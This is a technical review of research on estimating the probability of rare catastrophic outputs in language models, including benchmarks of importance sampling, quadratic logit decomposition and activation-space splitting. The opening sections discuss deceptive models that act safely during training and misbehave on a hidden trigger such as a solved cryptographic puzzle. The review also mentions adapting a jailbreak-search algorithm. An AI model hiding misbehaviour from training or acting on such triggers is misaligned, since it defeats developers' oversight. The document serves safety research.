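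The usual way to make the assistant safer is adversarial training, in which a red team searches for catastrophic inputs. Xu objects that users may try kinds of input the red team never considered, that attackers may search with more resources, and that a deceptive model may behave safely when it suspects it is being trained. He proposes treating the red team's procedure as the input distribution D instead. If the procedure is partly random, it has some probability of producing a catastrophic input, and an estimator could measure that probability even if the team never finds one.

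The estimate depends heavily on the detector, which Xu would base on a weaker, trusted model with extra time and the chance to question the assistant. If the assistant knows of a harmful action that the weaker model can never recognise, the estimate will not include it. The detector could also raise false alarms, and if these are more common than a deceptive model's mistakes, the estimate can't separate deceptive models from benign ones. ARC gave the detector lower priority because Xu thought they were more likely to fail at the estimation problem.

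### Modelling activations layer by layer

Suppose the detector reacts only when an action is extreme in 20 specific directions at once, and features inside the model make it extreme in each direction with probability 1/100. Xu would multiply these probabilities to estimate the chance of a catastrophe as (1/100)²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰, without needing an input that activates all 20 features. But if a single cause activates them all together, the true probability is 1/100. That seems a serious danger in trained networks, where many features may respond to the same fact about the input.

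Xu's general method works with activations, the numbers that a network computes at its internal layers:

1. Join the model and the detector into one network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise.
2. Choose a simple family of distributions, and describe the inputs by a member of that family.
3. Work out how the next layer changes this distribution, and replace the result with a close match from a simple family.
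4. Repeat step 3 up to the last layer, and read off the probability of a 1.

If the chosen family consists of finite lists of inputs, the answer is exact. But the method then amounts to running the network on every input in the list, which doesn't help if nobody can find an input that makes the network fail.

Xu next chooses a Gaussian distribution, which is defined by the average of each activation and the covariances between activations. Matching these at every layer gives the closest Gaussian by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Developers could then look for the Gaussian distribution over inputs with the highest estimated risk and train the model to lower that risk, much as they now train on single bad inputs.

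Xu acknowledges that activations generally stop being Gaussian after a non-linear step. Treating them as Gaussian anyway can cause large errors in the tails. For example, if a ReLU's input is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, its output has mean 0.40 and standard deviation 0.58. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation exceeds 4 with probability 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the ReLU's output does so with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, about 90,000 times as often. Sums over many units are usually closer to Gaussian, but this is only weak evidence about their extreme tails.

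The other proposal adapts sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers use to break activations down into a few active features from a large collection. Researchers normally train them on samples, which are unlikely to include any catastrophic inputs. Xu instead models each layer's activations as a sum

a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m,

where the v's are fixed feature directions and the a's are independent random strengths. The algorithm learns one layer's features from the model of the layer before it, by calculating a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence without drawing samples. In principle it can therefore respond to events that sampling would never reveal.

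But the divergence is an average over inputs, so a feature that matters on one input in a billion barely affects it. Xu gives the example of a "lethality" feature, which might be informative about catastrophes but nearly useless for describing ordinary behaviour. He calls finding a more suitable measure a major open question.

He also considers the layer-by-layer approach itself fundamentally flawed, because it loses track of how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function h(x) and passes the result on along with x. The next layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, so the true probability of outputting 1 is 1. But an estimator that can't analyze h treats the results as two independent coin tosses and returns 0.5. To do better, it would have to detect that both layers perform the same computation,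 which means modelling all the layers together.

Modelling a network's activations together creates a dilemma. If the estimator gives some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce, and the network checks its own activations for consistency, the estimator can predict that some inputs will fail the check when every real input passes. If the estimator allows only combinations that real inputs produce, it is describing a distribution over real inputs, and its estimate can be positive only if some of those inputs fail.

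Xu illustrates the second case with a function on N inputs that has a 50% chance of always being 0 and a 50% chance of being 1 on exactly one input. If nobody can tell which kind of function it is, 1/(2N) is a sensible estimate. But an estimator restricted to real inputs must generally return zero, because a positive answer requires knowing that some input gives 1. He suggests keeping only summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, even if no actual distribution has those values.

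### Reasonable guesses about intractable problems

Accurate estimation, like formal verification, is NP-hard in general, so Xu hopes for estimates that are good enough and illustrates the idea with logical formulas. Each formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not-x₃ or x₄", and the task is to find the share of true-or-false assignments that satisfy every clause. A clause with three different variables fails for one assignment in eight, so if we treat the clauses as independent, the estimated share for C clauses is (7/8)^C. For one formula with three clauses and five variables, the estimate is 67%, close to the true 62.5%.

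The presumption can also fail badly. For 100 random clauses that use 20 variables and never contain "not", the simple estimate of the chance that a random assignment satisfies them all is (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. But an assignment that makes most variables true is likely to satisfy every clause. Xu corrects for this by making a separate estimate for each possible number of true variables and averaging them, which gives about 2%, 13,000 times the simple estimate. He also describes using linear regression to account for individual variables that appear mostly with or without "not". This reduces the average squared error on random formulas, but can produce estimates below 0 or above 1.

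For formulas with randomly chosen signs, (7/8)^C is exactly right on average. A trained network is not random, and Xu accepts that treating it as random would give a terrible estimate. He hopes to start from that estimate and gradually add the information that training used to choose the weights. Since training is a feasible computation, following it might be feasible too. Xu gives no algorithm for doing this. Hilton later presented a more precise version of ARC's hope, the matching sampling principle.

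Even an accurate estimator would miss some deceptive models. A model might misbehave only when it sees the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that it expects somebody to solve. If the red team can't produce the solution, its distribution may give that input zero probability. A uniform distribution over all inputs includes it, but most of the failures there may be unrealistic, and reducing their total probability might not remove the one triggered by the solution. Xu answers that the estimator must understand future inputs as well as the model does, which is an unsolved problem.

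At this stage ARC had arguments for its approach but no published measurements. Xu reported only that ARC's experiments so far had not beaten importance sampling. The first figures came a month later, with a method called quadratic logit decomposition.

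## 2024: four estimators tested on small language models

The Alignment Research Center announced its first experimental paper on October 18, 2024. In it, Wu and Hilton compared quadratic logit decomposition with three other estimators on small language models. Two of the four estimators search for inputs that produce a rare output and then use importance sampling. The other two use only ordinary inputs and extrapolate from them. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, chose the paper for a spotlight in 2025. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), goes over the experiment again and describes some failed attempts.

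### The benchmark

The three models were transformers, the kind of network that chatbots use, with one, two and four layers. Large modern transformers can have more than a hundred. These models turn each input token into a vector of 512 numbers. Each layer updates the vectors and moves information between positions. At the end, the model multiplies the vector at the last position by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to get a logit for each of the 48,262 tokens in its vocabulary. The models were trained on web text and Python code.

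The rare event is that one chosen token t, the target, gets the highest logit. If M_i(x) is the logit of token i on input x, the probability to estimate is

p = Pr over x ∼ D of [ M_t(x) > M_i(x) for every other token i ].

The models run at temperature zero, so this is the probability that the next token is t. Wu and Hilton used eight input distributions:

| Name | Length in tokens | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
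| hex | 33 | Hexadecimal characters, as in a long random code |
| camel | 33 | Capitalised word pieces, weighted by their frequency in Python code |
| colon | 34 | Python tokens, with a colon at the end |
| if | 34 | Python tokens, with "if" at the start |
| caps | 21 | "He screamed:" or "She screamed:", then capital letters and punctuation |
| english | 26 | English words, word pieces and punctuation |
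| spanish | 25 | Word pieces, weighted by their frequency in Spanish text |
| icl | 29 | A pattern such as "A for American R for Return", ending with a random letter and "for" |

The token at each position is drawn independently of the others, so the "english" inputs are strings like "invent School not found from cm". A probability measured on them is weak evidence of how the model handles real English.

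To estimate the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. One run covers all possible targets because every input makes the model output some token. For each model and distribution, they picked 256 targets at random from those with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. The rarest of these may have come up only about five times, so their reference values are rough.

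Each estimator could use 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls. Wu and Hilton chose this limit so that naive Monte Carlo would almost never find a target, which holds for most of the range of target probabilities but not at the top. With that many samples, the chance of seeing the target at least once is about 6% when its probability p is 10⁻⁶ and 48% when p is 10⁻⁵.

The researchers developed their methods on the first four distributions in the table and ran only the finished versions on the other four, to avoid fitting the methods to the test distributions. The results were much the same on both sets.

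### Independent-token gradient importance sampling

The first estimator keeps the positions independent and changes only how probable each token is at each position. Its sampling distribution Q gives a token at position i the probability

Q_i(token) ∝ D_i(token) × exp(s_i(token)/T),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and s_i is the token's score. The score comes from gradients. It is a straight-line estimate of how much the target's logit would rise if that token stood at position i, averaged over inputs drawn from Q. T is a temperature, unrelated to the one used for generating text, and a lower T favours the high-scoring tokens more strongly.

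The scores depend on Q and Q depends on the scores, so the algorithm improves them together:

1. Set all the scores to zero, which makes Q the same as D.
2. Draw a batch of inputs from Q and run the model forwards and backwards on each. One backward pass gives a gradient for every token in the vocabulary at every position.
3. Make an importance-sampling estimate from this batch, giving each input that produces the target a weight of D(x)/Q(x).
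4. Update the scores with a moving average in which each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, then recompute Q.
5. Repeat from step 2, and return the average of all the batch estimates.

Suppose a token has a probability of 1% at some position, its score is 3 higher than that of every other token, and T is 1. Q gives it a probability of 0.01e³/(0.01e³ + 0.99), or about 17%. If the target appears only when three positions all have such a token, the combination comes up about once in 200 draws from Q, compared with once in a million under the original distribution.

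Of all possible distributions, the one given by the exponential formula makes the best trade-off between a high average score and a small Kullback–Leibler divergence from D. T sets how heavily divergence from D is penalized.

This estimator works poorly when a token's effect depends on the other tokens. Wu and Hilton's example is a model whose target logit is high only when the last two tokens are the same. Averaged over random inputs, no single token in either position scores much better than another, so the scores are of little use for choosing Q.

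### Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling

The second estimator scores the whole input by the logit that the model actually gives the target:

Q(x) ∝ D(x) × exp(M_t(x)/T).

This accounts for combinations, but the positions are no longer independent under Q, so there is no direct way to draw from it. Wu and Hilton use a Metropolis–Hastings walk instead. For its proposals they adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that writes jailbreak prompts by using gradients to find promising token replacements. Each step of the walk works as follows:

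1. Pick a random position i in the current input x.
2. Compute the gradient of the target's logit at that position, which gives an estimated effect g for every token in the vocabulary.
3. Draw a replacement token with probability proportional to D_i(token) × exp(g(token)/T), and call the new input x′.
4. Let φ(x′|x) be the chance of proposing x′ from x. Accept the new input with probability r = Q(x′)φ(x|x′) / (Q(x)φ(x′|x)), or always if r is above 1.
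5. Once the burn-in is over, record the current input after every step.

The two φ terms matter because the gradient makes the walk much more likely to propose some moves than their reverse. Suppose x′ is four times as probable as x under Q, but the walk proposes the move from x to x′ 20% of the time and the reverse move only 1% of the time. Then r is 4 × 0.01/0.2 = 0.2, and the walk accepts one such proposal in five. If the target's logit were a sum of separate contributions from each token, the gradient would predict every change exactly, so r would always be 1 and the walk would accept every proposal.

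The weight of an input is D(x)/Q(x) = Z × exp(−M_t(x)/T), where Z is the average of exp(M_t/T) over D. To save model calls, Wu and Hilton estimate Z from the same walk, using the fact that the average of exp(−M_t/T) over Q is 1/Z. Putting this into the importance-sampling formula gives

p̂ = (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over recorded inputs that produce t) / (sum of exp(−M_t/T) over all recorded inputs).

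As an invented example, suppose T is 1 and the walk records 1,000 inputs. Half have a target logit of 12 and produce the target, and the other half have a target logit of 4 and don't. Then p̂ is e⁻¹²/(e⁻¹² + e⁻⁴), or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴. One more input with a target logit of −2 would lower the estimate to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴. Ordinary inputs have the largest weights in the denominator, but the walk seldom visits them. Wu and Hilton found that how they estimated Z made little difference in practice, because most of the error came from other steps.

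Both samplers use only the target's logit. But that logit must also be higher than every other logit, so either sampler can use calls on inputs that raise both the target's logit and a competing one.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

The third estimator doesn't need any input that produces the target. It works with the activation v, the 512 numbers at the last position just before the model multiplies by the unembedding matrix. Each logit is a weighted sum of these numbers, so v determines the output.

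The numbers in v vary by different amounts and rise and fall together. Whitening removes both of these effects. It subtracts the mean μ, then rescales and mixes the numbers:

u = A⁻¹(v − μ), where A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ, the covariance matrix of v.

Every direction of u has variance 1, and perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. The estimator then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on n random inputs from D and whiten the activations.
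2. Find the shortest whitened vector that makes the model output t, and let d be its direction.
3. Split each sample into a part a along d and a part b perpendicular to it.
4. Pair every a with every b, which turns n real samples into n² synthetic ones.
5. Return the share of synthetic samples in which t has the highest logit.

A toy version has four samples, already whitened, in two dimensions with coordinates a and b. The target beats its two rivals when a is greater than both 0.5 + b and 0.5 − b. The closest winning point to the origin is a = 0.5, b = 0, so d points along the first coordinate.

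| Sample | a | b | a must exceed | Output is t? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | No |
| 2 | 1 | −1.4 | 1.9 | No |
| 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | No |
| 4 | −1 | −0.2 | 0.7 | No |

Naive Monte Carlo would return zero. But the a from sample 1 or 2 wins when paired with the b from sample 3 or 4, because 1 is greater than 0.7. So 4 of the 16 pairs win, and p̂ is 25%.

The 25% estimate relies on a and b being independent. In all four samples, a is high only when b is far from zero. If that isn't a coincidence, the true probability could be zero. Whitening doesn't help, because the correlation between a and b is already zero here. Parulekar and Liu later found that on real models this method mostly overestimates rare probabilities.

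With n = 65,536 there are 4.3 billion pairs, but the algorithm can count the winning ones without checking each pair. For a fixed b, the winning values of a always form a single interval, because each rival rules out everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the toy example, b = 0.2 wins with any a above 0.7. The algorithm sorts the a's once, finds the interval for each b, and looks up how many a's fall inside. Nearly all of the compute then goes to running the model n times.

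### Why the direction matters

Wu and Hilton wanted a direction d for which a and b are close to independent and contribute about equally to the rare event. To see why the second condition matters, suppose p is 10⁻⁹ and the event depends only on a. Then 65,536 samples will almost certainly contain no a that produces the event, and pairing the sampled a's with different b's doesn't help.

Suppose the event needs an unusual a and an unusual b, each with probability 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. About two samples will have a suitable a and two a suitable b, so about four of the 4.3 billion pairs will produce the event, which matches the event's true probability. The n² pairs are still less reliable than n² independent samples, because there is roughly a 24% chance that the 65,536 samples lack a suitable a or a suitable b, which makes the estimate zero. With 4.3 billion independent samples, the chance of a zero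 estimate would be only 1.4%.

If whitened activations follow a Gaussian distribution, the shortest vector is also the most probable activation that produces the target. Bai and colleagues' dominating points apply the same idea to inputs. As with dominating points, every activation that produces the target lies on the far side of a plane through the shortest vector's endpoint. A sample's value of a can therefore contribute to the estimate only if it is at least the shortest vector's length. If a were Gaussian, the largest of 65,536 values would typically be a little over 4, so the method would usually return zero for any target whose shortest vector was much longer than that.

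Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a Gaussian to one of the two parts, which gives a positive estimate even when no synthetic sample comes near the winning region, but it did worse than the ordinary version. They also tried other directions, including the target's own column of the unembedding matrix. Splitting activations into three parts would give n³ synthetic samples, about 3 × 10¹⁴, but the sorting trick would no longer work.

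### Gaussian logit difference

The fourth estimator is a simple baseline. For each sampled input, it records the target's logit minus the highest logit, and treats this margin as a Gaussian variable with mean m and standard deviation σ. The estimate p̂ is the probability that the Gaussian is above zero. If m is −12 and σ is 2, for example, zero is six standard deviations above the mean, and p̂ is about 10⁻⁹.

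An estimate this far into the tail is very sensitive to small errors. If σ were 2.2 instead of 2, the answer would be 25 times higher. The margin also has to be Gaussian six standard deviations out, where 65,536 samples can't show its shape. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced the exact Gaussian formula with a similar one,

p̂ = exp(−(k₁m/(σ + k₂))² + k₃) + k₄,

and chose the four constants to fit the true probabilities of the targets as well as possible.

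### Scoring the estimates

Ordinary squared error barely registers mistakes about tiny probabilities, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

loss = p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss is zero when the estimate is right, and 206 when the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰. Underestimating by a factor of two gives a loss of 0.31, and overestimating by the same factor gives 0.19. For a factor of ten, the losses are 6.7 and 1.4, respectively.

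The loss is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that if you are unsure about p, your expected loss is lowest when p̂ equals the average of the possible values of p, weighted by how likely you think each one is.

An estimate of zero makes the loss infinite, and several of the methods return zero often. Before scoring, Wu and Hilton therefore passed every estimate x through a correction,

x → αx^c + β,

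with α, β and c chosen to make the loss as small as possible. The constant β turns a zero into a small positive number and hardly changes larger estimates. Each combination of method and input distribution got its own correction. To guard against overfitting, they scored each target with a correction fitted to the other targets only.

With this correction, a method whose estimates are all ten times too high isn't penalized, because α = 0.1 fixes them. A method that returns pure noise can be given α = 0 and score about as well as the best constant estimate. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method can tell which targets are rarer, and by how much, more than whether its raw estimates are right. Parulekar and Liu point out that someone using an estimator in practice wouldn't have the true probabilities needed to fit the correction.

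The best constant also stands in for naive Monte Carlo, which nearly always returns zero and so can only give a constant after the correction. If the true probabilities were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, for example, the best constant would be their average, about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, and its loss would be about 2.4. Estimates that were too high or too low by a factor of two, equally often, would have a loss of 0.25.

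### Results

The two importance samplers performed best, followed by quadratic logit decomposition and then the Gaussian baseline. The ranking was the same when Wu and Hilton measured squared error on a logarithmic scale instead.

The Gaussian baseline was barely better than a constant, even with four parameters fitted to true probabilities. The mean and standard deviation of a target's margin therefore seem to contain very little information about how often the target has the highest logit in this probability range. Quadratic logit decomposition did clearly better using the same kind of random samples, so the activations contain some information that the margin's mean and standard deviation leave out.

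The independent-token importance sampler did better on the smaller models, and the Metropolis–Hastings importance sampler did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because larger models are less like linear functions and depend more on how tokens interact. The samplers' formulas fit that explanation. If the target's logit were a sum of separate contributions from each token, both methods would use the same Q. The independent-token sampler would then have the advantage, because its inputs are drawn independently and their weights can be computed exactly, while the Metropolis–Hastings walk produces inputs that resemble their neighbours and requires an estimate of Z. That advantage disappears once interactions matter enough that the independent-token Q misses the important inputs.

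The results also varied between input distributions. Metropolis–Hastings did better on hex and icl, and the independent-token sampler did much better on spanish, so the overall ranking doesn't show which of the two to use on a new distribution.

Stronger samplers than the two tested were available. The Alignment Research Center names Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo as one alternative. It builds many texts token by token and repeatedly copies the partial texts that look most likely to end in the desired way. It may well have done better, but Wu and Hilton did not implement it because they were more interested in activation extrapolation. Webb and colleagues' adaptive multi-level splitting could also have been adapted to this setting. Importance sampling's lead over quadratic logit decomposition may therefore be larger than the experiment suggests.

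Wu writes that the baselines his method beat were "quite weak" and that the result isn't particularly impressive. Early in the project, he and Hilton also tried a more ambitious approach, using estimators that carry means and covariances through the network layer by layer, much as Mark Xu had proposed. Wu reports that these did poorly because the real activations were far from Gaussian, especially for input distributions with only a few possible tokens.

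Quadratic logit decomposition avoids that problem by sampling activations at the end of the network, just before the logits. But this loses most of the intended benefit of the layer-by-layer approach. Wu calls the method a hybrid because it estimates the distribution of activations from samples and uses deduction only for the last step.

### From attacks to estimators and back

Wu and Hilton argue that any red-teaming method can become an importance-sampling estimator, as long as one can compute the ratio D(x)/Q(x) for the inputs it finds. Their Metropolis–Hastings estimator does this with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which searches for a single prompt that works, so its output can't be used to estimate how common such prompts are. Wu and Hilton turned the search into a random walk with a known long-run distribution, which let them weight the prompts it finds.

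The condition excludes many attacks. For example, a person who writes jailbreak prompts by hand can't say how likely they were to write any particular one, so their prompts can't be weighted.

The formula for an importance-sampling estimate shows why training a model to lower it is essentially adversarial training:

p̂ = (1/n) × (sum of D(x)/Q(x) over the drawn inputs that fail).

For a given set of draws, the only way to lower this estimate is to make some of the sampled inputs stop failing. The estimate also weights each failure by how much it matters under D. But if the search finds no failures, there is nothing to train on.

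Activation extrapolation doesn't have this limitation. In the toy example above, none of the four samples produced the target, but four synthetic combinations did. Training could move those combinations out of the region that produces the target, even though no known input corresponds to them. This is why Wu and Hilton remained interested in such methods even though other methods performed better.

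They made this argument without training a model to test it, and two problems seem likely. A count of winning pairs changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient, and developers would first need a smooth version of it. Training could also lower the estimate without changing the true probability, for example by making a and b dependent in a way that the estimator ignores.

Later in his thesis, Wu trains very small recurrent networks on an estimate, computed from their weights, of their accuracy on a simple task. This often gave more accurate networks than the standard method, though some estimators based on sampling did better still. The task did not involve rare failures.

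A related technique, latent adversarial training, also works without failing inputs. It searches for small changes to a model's activations that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The Alignment Research Center points out that this amounts to assuming that activations are distributed like the observed ones plus Gaussian noise. On this view, quadratic logit decomposition differs in its assumption about which unseen activations are plausible.

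### A negative result for ARC's ideas

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theorist for a little over a year and contributed some of the theory behind this project. In his series of posts *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, he explains why he became sceptical of ARC's plans. ARC recommends the series to readers who want to understand the objections.

A reader asked Matolcsi whether the low-probability paper was a sign that ARC's approach worked. He answered that it was a nice paper but a negative result for ARC's agenda, because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baseline. He must mean importance sampling by "baseline", since quadratic logit decomposition did beat the Gaussian baseline and the constant. He added that these were only first experiments and weren't conclusive, but that nobody should count the paper as evidence in favour of ARC's ideas.

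That seems a fair reading of the scores, but the benchmark favours search. A target was included only if random sampling had produced it at least five times in 4.3 billion tries, so a good search could hope to find inputs that produce any of the targets. ARC's case for activation extrapolation rests on failures that no search can find, and the experiment included none. Including them would be hard, because the true probabilities came from counting samples. The result therefore neither tests nor supports ARC's main claim. In October 2025, Hilton still argued that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than those that treat it as a black box.

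Wu and Hilton state two main limits of their work. The first is that all the inputs have independent tokens. The independent-token sampler can't be defined without this assumption, and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler needs it to draw proposals with little compute. They suggest using text from a second language model as the input distribution in future work. The two extrapolation methods could run on such text unchanged, because they need only samples, not the inputs' probabilities.

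The other limit is that the rare event is a single token at temperature zero. A developer worried about one particular token could block it with a filter. The failures people worry about take many tokens, or many actions in the outside world, as when a model makes a plan and carries it out. In quadratic logit decomposition, the event depends on one activation vector and has flat boundaries, which makes the counting fast. When a failure depends on a long answer, each token changes the activations that produce the next one, so no single vector determines the outcome and the method would need a new design.

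## 2026: scoring the estimates and splitting in activation space

Wu and Hilton ranked two importance samplers first, but only after a correction that a tester could not have made in practice. In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu scored uncorrected estimates on the same three transformers and eight input distributions. They also added a new estimator, which runs adaptive multi-level splitting on a model's activations. The two importance samplers came last in this uncorrected ranking.

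### What a zero should cost

Itakura–Saito loss penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, and the gap widens as errors grow. The loss is 992 for an estimate a thousand times too low and 5.9 for one a thousand times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which the importance samplers often return for the rarest targets. Parulekar and Liu call this zero-estimate collapse.

The other common losses don't solve the problem. Squared error on a logarithmic scale is also infinite at zero. Ordinary squared error is finite, but it is close to zero for any tiny estimate of a tiny probability.

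Parulekar and Liu propose the shifted-power Bregman loss instead. Bregman divergences are a family of measures of error, and this one is

L(p, p̂) = ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the true probability p as t moves from p to p̂, and the weight (t + ε)^(−α) makes that distance count more when t is closer to zero. To score an estimator on many targets, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2−γ) and average the results.

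The user chooses three numbers, α, ε and γ. A larger α penalizes underestimates more heavily relative to overestimates. The shift ε is a tiny positive number that keeps the weight, and so the penalty, finite at t = 0. A larger γ gives rare targets more weight. With γ = 1, a target ten times rarer gets ten times the weight for the same relative error, while with γ = 0 only the relative error matters, apart from a small distortion due to ε.

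To see how α works, set ε and γ to zero. After weighting, an estimate that is m times too high costs

∫ from 1 to m of (u − 1)u^(−α) du,

and one that is m times too low costs

∫ from 1 to m of (u − 1)u^(α−3) du.

The two integrals are equal when −α = α − 3, so α = 1.5. Both are then 2√m + 2/√m − 4. At α = 2 the formula gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and at α = 0, without the weighting, it gives half the squared error.

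For a target with p = 10⁻⁵ and the values of ε used in the main results, the costs are:

| Estimate | Cost at α = 1.5 | Cost at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |
| Zero | about 3,400 | about 30 million |

The loss for an estimate of zero is finite but fairly arbitrary, because it depends on ε. It is roughly 2√(p/ε) at α = 1.5 and p/ε at α = 2, so making ε a hundred times larger divides the loss by ten in the first case and by a hundred in the second. When Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the importance samplers fell steeply as ε grew, but the comparison between the two methods that work on activations hardly changed.

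They also present the loss as a proper scoring rule, meaning that the best estimate is the average of the possible values of p. The integral alone has this property, but the weight p^(α−2−γ) depends on the unknown p and changes the best estimate. Suppose p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁵. The average is 5 × 10⁻⁶, but at α = 1.5 and γ = 0 the estimate with the lowest expected loss is 10⁻⁷, fifty times lower. The same estimate minimises expected squared error on a logarithmic scale, a loss that Parulekar and Liu criticise for not being proper. At α = 2 and γ = 0 the weight is constant, so the average is the best estimate again.

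### Splitting on activations

Webb and colleagues' random walks nudged pixels by small amounts, which has no equivalent in text. Replacing one token can change a model's output completely. But by the end of the network, the input has become a vector of 512 numbers that can move a little in any direction. The new estimator, gradient activation AMLS (GA-AMLS), therefore does its splitting there:

1. Run the model on 65,536 random inputs and record the activation at the last position, just before the final normalisation, which rescales every vector to a standard size. A walk that starts before this step doesn't have to preserve that size.
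2. Whiten the activations, as in quadratic logit decomposition.
3. Describe each coordinate by a Student-t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian, and treat the coordinates as independent.
4. Pick 2,000 of the recorded activations and score each by its margin, the target's logit minus the highest other logit.
5. Run the usual splitting rounds until the level reaches zero, keeping the best 40% in each round and moving every activation 900 times.

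The heavy tails in step 3 matter a lot. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 6 about once in a billion draws. A Student-t variable has heavier tails the fewer degrees of freedom it has, and with five, the setting Parulekar and Liu use, it exceeds 6 about once in a thousand draws.

The moves in step 5 are Langevin moves, which combine a drift with random noise:

u′ = u + h·g(u) + √(2h)·ξ.

Here u is the whitened activation, h is the step size, ξ is Gaussian noise, and g is the gradient of the fitted log density. For five degrees of freedom, each coordinate of g is −6u/(5 + u²), so the drift pulls the activation back towards zero. The pull is 1 at u = 1 and only 0.57 at u = 10, where a Gaussian would give 10, so a coordinate that reaches an extreme value can stay there for a while. The usual Metropolis–Hastings rule then accepts or rejects each move, and the algorithm tunes h until the rule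 accepts about 57% of moves.

Only discarding the low scorers moves the copies towards the target, because the gradient contains no information about it. The drift helps the copies spread out plausibly. In tuning, Langevin moves did better than a plain random walk with twice as many steps.

GA-AMLS could take its inputs from ordinary text, like the two extrapolation methods of 2024, although nobody has tested it that way. It also doesn't need a backward pass through the whole model.

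It needs a lot of computation. Reaching 10⁻⁹ takes 23 rounds and about 41 million scored activations. On the two-layer model, an estimate for one target took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for quadratic logit decomposition, 72 for the independent-token sampler and 132 for the Metropolis–Hastings sampler.

Each estimate uses about 3 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, enough to run the two-layer model on roughly 8 million random inputs. The 256 estimates for one input distribution use as much compute as about 2 billion runs, half the number used to produce the reference values, and each random run provides data for every target at once. GA-AMLS would compare better with naive sampling on a large model, where a full run takes far more compute but scoring an activation still involves only the last step.

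### Which estimator wins depends on the loss

These are the average losses over the eight input distributions, with γ = 0:

| Estimator | 1 layer, α = 1.5 | 2 layers, α = 1.5 | 4 layers, α = 1.5 | 1 layer, α = 2 | 2 layers, α = 2 | 4 layers, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolis–Hastings sampler | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| Independent-token sampler | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
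| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67 | 54 | 47 | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

With symmetric penalties, GA-AMLS clearly beats quadratic logit decomposition on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly ties with it on the two-layer model. The tie is due to one distribution, the random hexadecimal codes, where GA-AMLS scored 273 and quadratic logit decomposition scored 66 (lower is better). Over the other seven distributions, the averages are 19 and 52. Across all three models, GA-AMLS did better on 20 of the 24 model-distribution pairs. The quadratic logit decomposition baseline was also stronger than in 2024, because Parulekar and Liu had found and fixed a bug in its public code.

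At α = 2 the order reverses, and quadratic logit decomposition wins all 24 comparisons. It mostly overestimates, and this loss penalizes overestimates only lightly. Its loss on many distributions was about 5, the same as for an estimate 400 times too high. GA-AMLS is closer to the true probability on most targets, but its estimates are sometimes far too low, and a few of these dominate its average loss.

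Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on the use. For an audit of catastrophic risks, they suggest an α between 3 and 6, which would favour methods that overestimate. But a tester who wants to err on the high side can also multiply the GA-AMLS estimates by a safety factor. At α = 2, a factor of 100 raises the penalty for a correct estimate from 0 to 3.6, and lowers the penalty for one that was a thousand times too low from 992 to 6.7.

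A tester also cannot rely on quadratic logit decomposition to overestimate. No estimate can exceed 1, so for targets in this range even the worst possible overestimate has a loss below 20 at α = 2. The method's average loss on the hexadecimal codes in the two-layer model is 14,600, which must come from severe underestimates.

The importance samplers' results are less damning than they look. At α = 1.5, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 30 when p is 10⁻⁹ and 3,400 when p is 10⁻⁵, so a modest number of zeros on the more common targets can produce averages in the hundreds. The averages don't show how good the non-zero estimates are.

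At α = 1.5, all the estimators do worse on average than a constant guess would. The targets have probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, so guessing 10⁻⁷ every time would never be wrong by more than a factor of 100. The loss on any target would be at most 16.2, which is lower than the average loss of every estimator in the table. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the constant guess would have an average loss of about 4.6.

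The constant has an advantage because it is chosen using the known range of the probabilities, but unlike the better estimators, it can't distinguish rarer targets from more common ones. Even so, a developer who needs to know whether a failure has probability 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹ can't yet rely on the raw estimate.

### The fitted distribution

Even with perfect sampling, GA-AMLS would estimate the probability of the target under the fitted distribution, not under the real distribution of activations. The two probabilities agree only if the fit is accurate far out in the tails, where there are few or no samples to check it against.

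Parulekar and Liu tested how much this matters by changing the degrees of freedom. They took 12 targets from each of three distributions on the two-layer model and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On the hexadecimal codes the results were:

| Fitted distribution | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
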